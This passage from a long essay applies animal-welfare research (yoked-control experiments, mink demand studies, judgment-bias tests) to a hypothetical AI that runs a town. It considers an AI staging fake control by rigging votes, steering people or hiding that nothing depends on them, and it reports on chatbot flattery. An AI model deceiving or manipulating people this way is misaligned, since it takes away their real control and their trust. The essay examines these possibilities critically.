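| 3. Health | Little disease or injury, good fitness, treatment by consent | A, +++ |
| 4a. Interactions with surroundings | Work, study and projects that take skill and make a difference | C, + |
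| 4b. Interactions with other people | Friends, family and the freedom to avoid people | A, +++ |
| 4c. Interactions with the AI | Dealings that people can understand, influence or avoid | D, + |
| 5. Mental state | The feelings that the evidence above suggests | Comfort, security and affection, with boredom and helplessness |

Ashcombe does best in the first three domains. Its food is varied, its apartments are quiet, and its doctors catch most cancers early. Its grade for the physical environment is slightly lower because the AI designed every street, and some residents find the place a little bland.

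Ashcombe first falls short in the fourth domain. People there have jobs, but the AI could do all of them better, and it quietly corrects mistakes overnight. A baker who burns the bread finds fresh loaves on the shelf in the morning. The baker gets some pleasure from baking but little challenge, because nothing depends on it. Personal relationships do much better, because people have plenty of time for them and the AI doesn't interfere when they fall in love or quarrel.

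Dealings with the AI get the worst grade, a D. The AI earns a plus for being polite, patient and predictable, but nobody can influence its important decisions or avoid them. Suppose 9,000 residents don't mind this, but the other 1,000 have felt useless for years. The D describes the welfare of those 1,000. One of them, a retired engineer, has written to the AI eleven times because she thinks it put the flood wall on the wrong side of the river, and each time she has received a courteous reply.

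The engineer benefits because the model doesn't add its grades together. The AI can't use good dinners to cancel out her sense of helplessness, so the D stays on the record. On the Council's scale, her life would probably still count as worth living, and many of her neighbors would count as having a good life. But the grades depend heavily on who fills in the form. In *Introducing the Mellorater*, Wilkins, McGreevy and colleagues (2024) turned the model into an app in which keepers rate their agreement with 18 statements about their animal's life. They acknowledge that keepers' answers are subjective, which matters in Ashcombe because the keeper there is the AI.

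Even an honest assessor would miss some things, because the Five Domains leave out the fourth and highest level of agency described in Littlewood and colleagues' 2023 paper. The paper calls this level "aspirational", and it involves planning and setting long-term goals. The Five Domains omit it because the evidence suggests that it is less prominent in other animals, but for humans the omission is a large gap. A woman in Ashcombe might want to found a hospital and spend 20 years on it, accepting a good deal of frustration. An assessor would record her frustration and any enjoyment, but the model has no grade for whether she could pursue the plan at all.

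The grades could also improve for bad reasons. If Ashcombe's schools stopped teaching that towns once governed themselves, the next generation might never think to ask for self-government. They would be like Brambell's hen, which has no urge to brood, while their parents were more like the cockerel in the low cage. The D might rise to an A, although the residents would have no more power than before and would know less. The grades would also be the same whether the AI had to keep feeding the town or could stop whenever it liked, unless the residents worried that it might stop.

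An assessor would treat the engineer's letters of complaint as evidence about her, just as a horse's kicking at its stable door is evidence about the horse, and would record them as signs of frustration. The AI could bring her grade back up by moving the flood wall or by finding her an absorbing hobby. If both left her equally content, an assessor using the model would give her the same grade either way. Neither list includes whether she is right about the river.

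## Is good provision enough without control, choice and challenge?

The AI looks after the people of Ashcombe very well, and they have almost no influence over it. This isn't obviously bad for them. Animals with more control over their lives often seem to do better, but that may just be because they get more of what they want. A monkey that can open its own food box probably eats better than one that waits for a keeper, so if it is also calmer, the reason might be the food.

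Psychologists separate the effects of control from those of provision with the *yoked design*. Two animals receive the same things at the same times, but only one controls what they both get. For example, when one monkey presses its lever, a grape drops into both cages. The second monkey may have a lever too, but pressing it does nothing. If the first monkey becomes bolder or healthier than the second, the number of grapes can't explain the difference.

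### Dogs, rats and electric shocks

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the most famous yoked experiment, which the two psychologists ran in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. They gave two of the groups electric shocks in a hammock. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group was yoked to a partner in the first, so its shocks began and ended with its partner's, whatever it did. The third group got no shocks. A day later, the psychologists put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had controlled their shocks soon did so, as did the dogs that had never been shocked. Six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

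Within a few years, about 150 dogs had gone through inescapable shocks. About two thirds failed the later test. A dog that failed typically ran around for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped. The other third escaped as if nothing had happened to them.

Maier and Seligman called the failure *learned helplessness*. On their definition, an animal controls an outcome $O$ if there is some action $A$ that changes how likely the outcome is:

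$$P(O \mid A) \neq P(O \mid \text{not } A)$$

Nothing the yoked dogs did changed the probability that the shock would end. Maier and Seligman thought that the dogs had learned this, expected the same elsewhere and stopped trying.

Half a century later, Seligman and Maier reversed their explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) points out that the helplessness wore off within two or three days, which is odd if the animals had learned a general lesson. Later experiments compared rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel with yoked rats, which received the same shocks but could not stop them. Prolonged shocks activate cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, and this makes the rat passive and fearful. If the rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and dampens the response. When researchers switched that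 region off, rats with a working wheel still turned it but ended up as passive as the yoked rats. When researchers activated the region in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, although they had never had control.

On this newer account, passivity is the normal response to prolonged suffering, and control protects against it. The protection can last, as rats that could control shocks in adolescence coped with uncontrollable shocks 56 days later.

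We can therefore learn less from the shock experiments about a place like Ashcombe than it first seems. A comfortable life without control might be damaging too if lack of control did the damage, but if the shocks did, a keeper that prevented everything like a shock might not need to offer the protection that control gives. Still, no keeper could prevent every bereavement or broken heart, and people who had never controlled anything important might be badly prepared for one.

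Control also protects animals less widely than the dog experiments suggested. It didn't help female rats, which learned to turn the wheel just as well as males but seem to have done it out of habit, without engaging the part of the brain that registers control. Even in male rats, it didn't reduce the release of stress hormones. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes an experiment with a different result in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys that could press a lever to avoid a loud noise had about as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as monkeys that heard no noise, while monkeys without control had more. Cortisol also rose in monkeys that had control and then lost it, and they became more aggressive.

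People seem to respond much as the monkeys did. *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* reports an experiment in which ten volunteers sat through 100-decibel noise, roughly as loud as a power tool, on two days. They felt more helpless, anxious and depressed, and had higher levels of stress hormones, on the day they couldn't control it. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people who had experienced a series of uncontrollable events made less effort to avoid the next unpleasant one, but they recovered once they had control again.

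### Controlling food and light

Ashcombe's residents get good dinners rather than electric shocks, so a better comparison is with experiments in which animals control pleasant things. In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. Two groups had levers and similar devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had devices that didn't work, but received the same things whenever a monkey in the first two groups earned them. The fifth group grew up in ordinary laboratory cages without these extras.

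From the age of about six months, the monkeys took tests. Those that had been in control were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys were, and they explored a playroom more. When the experimenters separated them from their companions, they coped better than the yoked monkeys only if there was something they could do about it. On most measures, the yoked monkeys were no different from the monkeys in ordinary cages, even though they had received a richer supply of good things.

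Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, studied 12 infant monkeys. Some had a lever that delivered treats, and the others got the same treats without control over them. The infants with a working lever later reacted more calmly to an unfamiliar place when they were alone, but the two sets did equally well in company. This is probably the most relevant experiment for a keeper that plans to provide everything, though it is small. Monkeys that live together affect each other, so in practice it compares two groups with two others.

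Provision made more of a difference to adult marmosets. In *The psychology of control*, Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012) gave 12 pairs control over an extra lamp that also warmed the cage, while 12 yoked pairs got the same light and heat at the same times. The lamp was good for both groups, judging by how the marmosets moved about and how often they scent-marked their cages. They found that control over the lamp did more good than the lamp alone.

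Yoking doesn't separate the effect of control from the effect of timing, because the yoked marmoset gets as much light as its partner but gets it when the partner wants it. Some of the advantage of control may therefore come from good timing, and a keeper that knew when each marmoset wanted light could provide the same timing without giving up any control. Human keepers rarely know their animals that well, but an advanced AI might know its humans well enough to do this.

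### An open door

To test the effects of choice, Ross (2006), in *Issues of choice and control*, watched two sibling polar bears at a zoo for 12 weeks. For the first six weeks, the bears had to stay outside where visitors could see them. For the last six, they could also go into their indoor dens, and they paced less and played together more. According to Englund and Cronin, the bears spent only 2% more of their time in the dens when the dens were open, which suggests that they benefited more from having the choice than from the dens.

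*Choice and control for animals in captivity* (Kurtycz, 2015) describes similar results with other species. Four giant pandas that could go into a back room were less agitated and had less cortisol in their urine. They spent a third of their time in the room but were calmer even when they stayed out of it. Kurtycz and two colleagues found that chimpanzees groomed each other more when they could go outdoors, even when they stayed inside. Gorillas' social behavior didn't change, but they became less active.

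The simplest explanation is that the animals liked knowing they could leave. People are glad to have a fire exit they never use, and a bear may be glad to have a den when a crowd is at the window. That is a good reason to leave doors open, but it doesn't show that animals enjoy choice for its own sake.

It is also unclear how much the animals improved. The bears were always observed with the door closed first, so a change in the weather or the number of visitors could have affected them. Kurtycz counts both the livelier chimpanzees and the quieter gorillas as better off. Either reading may be right, but a study that can count opposite changes as improvements is unlikely to find that the animals didn't benefit. Pacing is also an uncertain sign of poor welfare. Sherwen and Hemsworth (2019), in *The Visitor Effect on Zoo Animals*, note that farmed mink with more repetitive behavior had lower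 levels of stress hormones, perhaps because the behavior relieves some of the frustration. The panda study is more convincing because it measured hormones as well as behavior.

### Choosing for its own sake

To find out whether animals value choice for its own sake, researchers need to offer two options that lead to the same result. Perdue, Evans and colleagues did this with six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014). The monkeys used a joystick to play four simple computer games, such as chasing a moving circle, and earned banana-flavored pellets. Before each round, they picked one of two icons. One let them choose the order of the games, and the other had the computer choose it. The games and pellets were the same either way.

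When the computer picked a random order, all 11 monkeys came to prefer choosing, though only after many hundreds of rounds. But a random order often started with a game the monkey didn't like much. So the experimenters also had the computer repeat the order the monkey had last chosen. This removed the flaw in ordinary yoking, because each monkey got its preferred order without having to choose it.

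The preference for choosing became much weaker. The experimenters ran this version three times with new icons, for 480 rounds each. In the first run, only one of the 11 monkeys significantly preferred to choose. By the third run, four of the five rhesus monkeys did. Of the five capuchins that did more than one run, two preferred to choose in the second, and none did in the third.

Perdue and colleagues also say that no monkey preferred to have the computer decide, but they tested only for a preference for choosing. A capuchin named Logan picked the choosing icon 23% of the time in the first run, which is very unlikely to be chance. He may have liked the look of the other icon. Still, the results are weak grounds for claiming that all monkeys, let alone all animals, prefer to choose.

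Other evidence suggests that choosing has some appeal for animals. Englund and Cronin describe capuchins that could pick between two icons with the same average reward. If they ignored an icon, it gradually shrank and then vanished. The monkeys sometimes picked the icon they liked less, to keep it available. Rhesus monkeys also did better at computer tasks when they chose the tasks themselves than when a researcher assigned the same ones.

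More options aren't always better, at least for people. Perdue and colleagues cite an experiment in which more shoppers stopped at a stall with 24 jams than at one with six, but those who saw six were more likely to buy jam. Adding another hundred dishes to Ashcombe's menu would probably do little for anyone.

### Working for free food

In the 1960s, Jensen found that rats would press a lever for food even when the same food lay in a dish beside them. This behaviour is called *contrafreeloading*, and *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists many other species that do it, including pigs, giraffes, crows, chickens and Siamese fighting fish. Contrafreeloading seems to contradict the theory that animals try to get the most food for the least effort.

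Zoo animals also work for food they could get without effort. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, grizzly bears took some of their food from ice blocks and boxes even when the same food was freely available. Maned wolves spent more time searching for scattered food than eating from a tray, and got half their diet by searching. Time is an imperfect measure of preference, since opening a box takes longer than emptying a bowl, but an animal that only wanted calories wouldn't open the box when it could eat from the bowl.

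Not every animal likes to work for food, though. Domestic cats prefer food they can get freely (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021, *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*). Pet dogs are willing to work for food but don't prefer it (*Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*). Domestication alone doesn't seem to explain this, since pigs and chickens are among the animals that do like to work.

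A common explanation is that the animals are working for information. In the wild, a food source can run out, so it helps to keep checking others. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* mentions gerbils that prefer hard-to-reach food when it is hidden, but take the easy food when they can see both. An animal that was certain of its next meal might stop working for food. If so, people who trusted an AI to feed them might lose interest in growing food. But people also do crosswords and climb mountains, which give them hardly any information about future meals, so this explanation can't account for everything people like about a challenge.

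Zoos use this taste for work in *enrichment*, which means changing a captive animal's surroundings or routine to give it something worthwhile to do. Some laws now require enrichment for certain animals. *Welfare Through Competence* (Webber, Cobb and Coe, 2022) describes devices from the 1970s at Portland Zoo that let primates in bare enclosures earn food by pressing buttons and levers in response to lights. Keepers now also use food puzzles, new smells, climbing structures and company. Some zoo animals learn to switch on their own heaters or sprinklers, according to *Handling and Training of Wild Animals* (Brando and Norman, 2023).

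A challenge has to suit the animal. Webber and colleagues report that animals have often ignored, feared or smashed new devices, and that even initially popular devices can fall into disuse. A puzzle stops being a challenge once the animal has mastered it, so the keeper has to find new ones. An advanced AI would no doubt be better at inventing puzzles than any zoo, but people might still tire of puzzles meant only to keep them busy.

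Most of the animal evidence comes from primates, as Englund and Cronin acknowledge, and some of the best-known results come from two bears or four pandas. Most studies lasted no more than a few months, so they can't show what decades of dependence would do. There may also be publication bias, since a zoo that opened a den and saw no change might never have written it up. Researchers know little about what happens when keepers take a choice away. Badihi, Morris and Buchanan-Smith (2007), in *The effects of increased space, complexity and choice, together with their loss*, suggest that this may be harmful, but they studied a single family of marmosets that lost a large and interesting enclosure along with the choice.

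### Houseplants and student visitors

Nursing homes resemble Ashcombe more than any zoo does, and two experiments from the 1970s gave their residents more control. In the first, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk about how much the residents could decide for themselves. They could choose a houseplant to look after and a night to see a film. On another floor, the administrator talked about how well the staff would care for everyone. Those residents also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff assigned their film night.

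Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved on overall ratings, compared with 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

The deaths are weak evidence, although they made the experiment famous. After Langer and Rodin corrected a mistake in their statistics, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the talk and the plants did nothing. The experiment also compared only two floors, so a particularly good nurse on one could have affected the results. And most of the second group was rated as getting worse within three weeks, which is surprisingly fast for people whose care had hardly changed.

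Richard Schulz's experiment was closer to a yoked design. For about two months, students visited residents of a retirement home. Ten residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Another ten got similar visits and knew in advance when to expect them, ten got them without warning, and ten got no visits. The residents who controlled their visits did better than those whose visits came as a surprise, but no better than those who knew the schedule.

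Some of what looks like a benefit of control may therefore be a benefit of predictability, which a keeper can offer without giving up any power. Brando and Norman mention a similar result with captive capuchins, which showed fewer signs of anxiety when keepers knocked before coming in. But predictability doesn't always have the same effect as control. In *Control warning signals and distress in infancy*, a study of one-year-old children, control over a possibly frightening stimulus made boys less afraid and made both sexes more willing to approach it. A warning signal made neither sex more willing to approach and made girls more afraid.

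Schulz and a colleague, Barbara Hanusa, checked on the residents again two to three and a half years after the experiment. Those who had benefited from the visits had declined, while the others had stayed about the same. The students had given the first group something to arrange or look forward to, and then left. Residents who knew the schedule but didn't control it declined too, so losing control can't be the whole reason. Langer and Rodin's residents kept some of their gains at 18 months, perhaps because nobody told them they were no longer in charge of their own lives.

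Together with the laboratory studies, these two small experiments make it plausible that control helps people feel and cope better, but neither experiment shows that control keeps old people alive. The findings also suggest that a keeper should be careful about offering control it might later withdraw.

### Would staged control be enough?

Much of the benefit seems to come from *feeling* in control. Perdue and colleagues suggest that animals may need only to believe they have a choice, and Kurtycz cites 1977 research in which people benefited from control they only thought they had. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links the effects of stress to how much control people perceive. The yoked rats with an activated prefrontal cortex were protected even though they had no control. An AI that cared only about how people feel might try to make them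 feel in control while keeping the power itself.

Crudely faked control wouldn't work. The yoked dogs could press their panels, but pressing had no effect on when the shocks ended. To fool a careful observer, the outcome would have to follow the action reliably, and then the control would be real by Maier and Seligman's definition. If a lamp comes on when a resident presses the switch and not otherwise, the resident controls the lamp, however much machinery the AI has put in between.

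So the AI would have to fake something else. It could hold a vote and make up the result, or steer people into voting for what it had already decided. It could also make sure that nothing depended on what people did. In Ashcombe's bakery, for example, the baker has as little control over the bread supply as a yoked dog had over its shocks. The baker can tell for now, because fresh loaves appear after a bad night, but a more devious AI would hide this by swapping the loaves in the oven.

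A challenge can be artificial without being deceptive. A zookeeper who hides food in a box could have put it in a bowl, but the bear still gets the food by opening the box. Mountaineers know that a helicopter could take them to the top. An AI could openly set people difficult tasks, or leave them things to do that it could do better, without deceiving anyone about what they had achieved.

One problem with staged control is that people might find out. They would then lose control they thought they had, which went badly for the monkeys with the noise, and would have good reason to doubt everything else the AI had told them. But a clever enough AI might never be caught, so if staged control is always wrong, something must be wrong with it even when nobody finds out.

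Real control lets animals and people change their circumstances, which the feeling of control alone can't do. A bear with access to its den can get away from a crowd it dislikes, even if its keepers never work out what was bothering it. If it only felt free to leave, it would still be in front of the crowd. Similarly, people who vote to close a factory because it pollutes their water need it to close. Faked results would reassure them, but they would still be drinking polluted water.

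People also want to achieve things, not just feel that they have. Suppose the woman in Ashcombe who wanted to found a hospital spends 20 years on it, and the AI fills the wards with actors who pretend to recover. She might die happy, but she wanted to cure people and cured nobody. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would have to say she lost nothing. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

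The drawback of real control is that people can fail. An AI might reasonably keep more control over a nuclear reactor than over a bakery, since a ruined batch of bread does little harm. But if the baker is really in charge, the AI has to stop replacing ruined loaves, and the town will have no bread on some mornings.

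## How can a keeper find out what those in its care want?

Before the AI in Ashcombe puts the baker in charge of the bakery, it should find out whether the baker wants the job. Farmers and zookeepers regularly face questions like this and have to work out the answers from what their animals do.

### Choosing and paying

The simplest method is to offer an animal two things and see which it picks. Brambell's committee thought that thin hexagonal wire was bad for hens' feet and recommended a heavier mesh for cage floors. In 1973, the researchers Hughes and Black let hens choose, and the hens spent more time on the thin wire, so the committee had apparently guessed wrong. But the test compared only cage floors, and a hen that prefers one kind of wire to another may dislike both.

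A simple choice also doesn't show how much the animal cares. To measure that, researchers make it work for what it wants, for instance by pressing a lever or pushing open a weighted door. The Oxford zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins argued in *From an animal's point of view* (1990) that how hard an animal will work for something indicates how it feels about it. If it keeps working for the thing as the effort required rises, its demand is *inelastic*, and an animal deprived of something it wants that badly may well be suffering.

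The best-known test of this kind involved mink, which farmers keep for fur in wire cages less than a meter long. Wild mink live along rivers and often hunt in the water. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave each of 16 farm mink an ordinary cage and seven extra compartments. One had a shallow bath, another had a second nest made of hay, and others had things like tennis balls or traffic cones. Over six weeks, the researchers made the door to each compartment heavier, up to 1.25 kilograms, more than many female mink weigh. The mink valued the bath most on every measure of how hard they would work to reach a compartment.

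Time would have given a different answer. Englund and Cronin cite earlier work in which mink with access to both spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in baths. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a mink visits a nest box 8 times a day for an hour each time, and a bath 20 times a day for 6 minutes each time. That adds up to eight hours in the nest box and two in the bath. Then someone adds weights to the doors:

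| Door weight | Visits to nest box | Visits to bath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5 kg | 4 | 18 |
| 1 kg | 1 | 16 |
| 1.5 kg | 0 | 12 |

Economists measure how sensitive demand is to price with its *elasticity*:

$$e = -\frac{\text{change in } \log(\text{visits})}{\text{change in } \log(\text{price})}$$

When the weight doubles from 0.5 to 1 kilogram, visits to the nest box fall from 4 to 1, so their elasticity is $\log 4 / \log 2 = 2$. Visits to the bath fall only from 18 to 16, which gives an elasticity of about 0.17. The animals spend more time in the nest box because sleeping takes hours and a swim takes minutes, but the added weight reduces their visits to the bath much less. Similarly, most people spend more time each year brushing their teeth than attending weddings, but they would pay more to see their daughter get married than to brush their teeth.

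Mason and colleagues then locked some of the doors for a day at a time and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine. It rose by 34% when the mink couldn't reach the bath and by 50% when they had no food, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. It didn't rise when they couldn't reach the hay nest or an empty compartment. After more than 70 generations of breeding on farms, the mink still seemed to want to swim.

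Each mink already had a nest box in its home cage, so the experiment measured how much the mink valued a second nest. A person with a good bed won't pay much for another one, even though they need a bed. Similarly, the mink's low effort to reach the hay nest doesn't show that they can do without a nest.

The evidence about swimming is also less clear than it first looked. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper, who had worked on the original experiment, reviewed it in *To swim or not to swim* (2008). In one study, 14 of 40 mink never entered the bath. When Warburton and Mason shut mink out of a bath again in 2006, the animals scrabbled to get in, but their stress hormones didn't rise significantly. Another team did find a rise, which was greatest in the second week. Vinke and colleagues suggest that a locked door might upset a mink whatever is behind it, although locking mink out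 of the hay nest or the empty compartment had no such effect in 2001.

The review concludes that swimming is probably not an innate need for mink. On this view, having swimming water creates the wish for it, and mink that have never swum show no consistent signs of missing it. But the review also reports that young mink with swimming water play more, so mink could lose something by never having it, even if they never missed it. Keeping them from ever swimming may therefore not be the kindest policy. A 2025 European scientific opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, lists the lack of open water among the hazards for farmed mink.

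### Reading an animal's mood

An animal may have the things it will pay for and still feel bad most of the time. To get at its general mood, researchers use the fact that people in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when something is ambiguous. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, describe the original *judgment-bias test*, which Harding, Paul and Mendl developed with rats in 2004:

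1. The experimenters teach a rat that one tone means it can get food by responding in a certain way.
2. They teach it that a second tone means it must respond differently to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise.
3. They play a tone halfway between the two.
4. If the rat responds as if food were coming, they call the response optimistic. If it responds as if noise were coming, they call it pessimistic.

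Lagisz and colleagues combined 71 studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions respond more optimistically. The average effect was small, though larger when they left out the tones the animals already knew. The test is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for deciding whether a particular rat is happy.

The test can also fail to find anything. *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice* (Siewert, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2026) used two versions, one with a touchscreen and one with tunnels of different lengths. Shortly before testing, the researchers took away most of the nesting material and shelter from half of the cages. Those mice were no more pessimistic than the others in either version, although their stress hormones may have risen slightly. Perhaps they weren't very upset, since they still had a plastic tunnel to hide in, or perhaps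 they were and neither version detected it. It is hard to tell which, because there is no independent way to check how a mouse feels.

### When animals choose badly

What an animal wants depends on the life it has had. *What do animals want?* (Franks, 2019) describes experiments in which rats worked hard for opioids. In the 1970s, other researchers gave rats company and a more interesting place to live, and those rats avoided morphine. Later attempts to repeat this finding had mixed results, but it is still a good reason to be careful about assuming that a miserable animal will be better off with whatever it works to get.

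An animal's choice also depends on what else is available. It may prefer A to B when offered only those two, but choose B once C is added. A keeper who knew this could steer the animal toward B by adding C, even if the animal never picked C.

Animals sometimes make choices that are bad for them. Dogs will eat chocolate, which is poisonous to them. Franks also mentions a study that found no evidence that pigs would work for a rubber mat, although such mats help keep them comfortable. And humans have spent thousands of years breeding animals that are less inclined to run away from them, so an animal's contentment with its keeper may partly be a result of that breeding.

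The most serious problem is that researchers can only test the options they think of, and they usually think of ones that would fit into existing farms or zoos. Franks points out that this rules out the most basic question, whether the animal wants to leave captivity.

### Dawkins's two questions

In *Using behaviour to assess animal welfare* (2004), Dawkins argues that to assess an animal's welfare, we need to find out only whether it is healthy and whether it has what it wants. Other measures matter only so far as they help answer these two questions. For example, a caged migratory bird may be in perfect health, but in autumn it repeatedly tries to escape, so it does not have what it wants.

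Dawkins illustrates the approach with an experiment on hens. Some had access to an extra compartment with wood shavings and sprouting wheat, while others had one with a bare wire floor. The first group spent more time in their extra compartment, but they also had more stress hormones in their droppings and laid eggs with thinner shells. Dawkins gives more weight to where the hens chose to spend their time, even though a simple count of the measures would favor bare wire by two to one. Stress hormones also rise when animals eat or mate, so she thinks the hens were probably just excited.

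She may be right about the hens, but a keeper who always explained bad signs as excitement would never find anything wrong with what animals chose. The test also doesn't settle what to do when its two parts conflict, as they do for the dog that wants chocolate. Owners normally put the dog's health first. Most people think human adults should decide for themselves, which is why mountaineering is legal.

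Dawkins deliberately leaves consciousness out of her definition of animal welfare. Birch (2022), in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, thinks this makes welfare easier to measure, but that the definition captures less of why welfare matters morally. This trade-off is less of a problem with humans, since nobody seriously doubts that they have feelings.

Her test works better than the Five Domains for Ashcombe's retired engineer, who thinks the flood wall is on the wrong side of the river. An absorbing hobby might improve the engineer's Five Domains grade, but she would still not have what she wants. Her neighbors may want the wall where it is, though, and the AI can't tell from a list of everyone's wants whose should prevail.

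### Asking people

It could take years of experiments to learn what a mink wants and why, but an AI could ask the engineer, and she could explain her reasons. She wants to move a wall only to stop the east bank from flooding, so a relief channel might satisfy her just as well.

She can also refuse every option, which a hen choosing between two floors can't do, or object to the question itself. If the AI asks which side of the river she would prefer, she can reply that the town should decide, even if the AI hadn't thought of that option.

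But people don't always give accurate answers. Surveys of how much people drink often account for only about half of the alcohol sold. The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people may also stop complaining because they have come to expect so little. He cited a health survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although the widows were probably in worse health.

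Watching what people do wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. A widow who thinks her health is normal probably doesn't go to the doctor, so her behavior would mislead an AI just as her words would.

Mood tests do not yet offer a way around this problem. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (2026) reports that people with depressed or anxious traits tend to interpret ambiguous signals as bad news, but that nobody has validated the human version of the judgment-bias test in patients with depression.

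### How AI systems already infer what people want

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a computer observes someone's behavior and works out what goals would explain it. Many versions assume that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that someone chooses option $a$ is then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

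where $U(a)$ is how much they value that option, the sum covers all the options, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose a woman drives to work along the coast on 88% of days and takes the highway on the rest. If $\beta$ is 1, she values the coast road 2 units more than the highway, since $e^2/(e^2+1)$ is about 0.88.

The AI might conclude that she likes the sea, but perhaps she hasn't heard that the roadworks on the highway are finished. She might even hate the coast road. If $\beta$ is −1 and all her values are reversed, so that she reliably picks what she likes least, the formula predicts exactly the same behavior. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this is a general problem, and that favoring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it. An AI has to assume something about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want, and it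 can't check that assumption from their behavior alone.

Chatbot developers use a method similar to the hen experiment. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train one model to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. This method has a similar drawback, which is that the better of two answers may still be bad.

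Social media companies mostly rely on *engagement*, such as what people click on, share and spend time looking at. This resembles measuring a mink's wants by the hours it spends in each compartment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. When asked what they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

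Direct feedback can mislead too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and said the company had focused too heavily on short-term feedback. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for their potential to distort people's beliefs or values, or lead people to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where this potential was greater. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but they might feel differently a month later if, for example, they sent their sister an angry letter that the chatbot drafted.

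### Trusting behavior over a person's word

An AI that had watched someone for 30 years might predict what she would enjoy better than she could. That would be a good reason to suggest things to her, but not to overrule her, since she may care about more than enjoyment.

Behavior is sometimes better evidence than words. A doctor choosing a dose of anesthetic needs to know how much a patient really drinks, whatever the patient says. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to say what they want, so a nurse has to notice which foods they push away. Neither the doctor nor the nurse is setting aside what a person says they want, though, because the doctor is checking a fact and the nurse has no clear statement to go on.

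Finding out what people want is harder when they say one thing and then do something else. Some gamblers ask casinos to ban them and later try to get in anyway. A casino that went by their behavior would let them in and take their money. Most people would say it should respect the earlier request, which the gamblers made because they knew they would try to come back.

East Germany's official record of what people wanted was misleading. The government regularly reported that about 99% of voters had backed its list of candidates, but more than two and a half million people left the country between 1949 and 1961. Voting against the list was risky, so leaving was much better evidence of what people thought.

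The casino and the East German government would each have benefited from trusting the wrong evidence. An AI keeper would face the same temptation, so it should be most suspicious of whichever interpretation suits it. It should take seriously both complaints from people who seem content and repeated attempts to leave by people who say they are happy. It would sometimes investigate complaints from people who were fine, but an advanced AI could probably spare the time.

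People's behavior can show that they are unhappy with a keeper only if they are free to act. Until August 1961, East Germans could leave by taking a train to West Berlin. Far fewer left after the Berlin Wall went up, but this didn't mean they liked the government any better.

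## Why do some species do well in captivity and others badly, and which do humans resemble?

Captives who can't leave can't show whether they want to, but comparing species can give some idea of which animals captivity suits. Cockatiels show few signs of stress as pets, while grey parrots in similar homes often chew or pluck out their own feathers. *Nature calls* (Emma Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as 40% of grey parrots do this. Nobody has ever kept all of humanity captive, so the features that make other species struggle are one of the few clues to how humans would get on.

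### Species as data points

Researchers look for these features with *phylogenetic comparative methods*. They first work out an average for each species, such as the share of its captive members that pace. Then they test whether some trait of the species' life in the wild predicts that average. In the simplest version, they fit a line

$$y_i = a + b x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is how much species $i$ paces in captivity, $x_i$ is the wild trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the trait leaves unexplained. Each species counts as one data point, however many animals it includes.

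Related species need special treatment. Suppose six species of macaw bite the bars of their cages and six species of lovebird don't. Macaws have larger brains than lovebirds, but they also have larger beaks and longer lives, and they inherited much of this from a common ancestor. The twelve species are closer to two pieces of evidence than to twelve. The researchers therefore assume that the unexplained parts for two species are more alike the longer the evolutionary history $t_{ij}$ that the two share:

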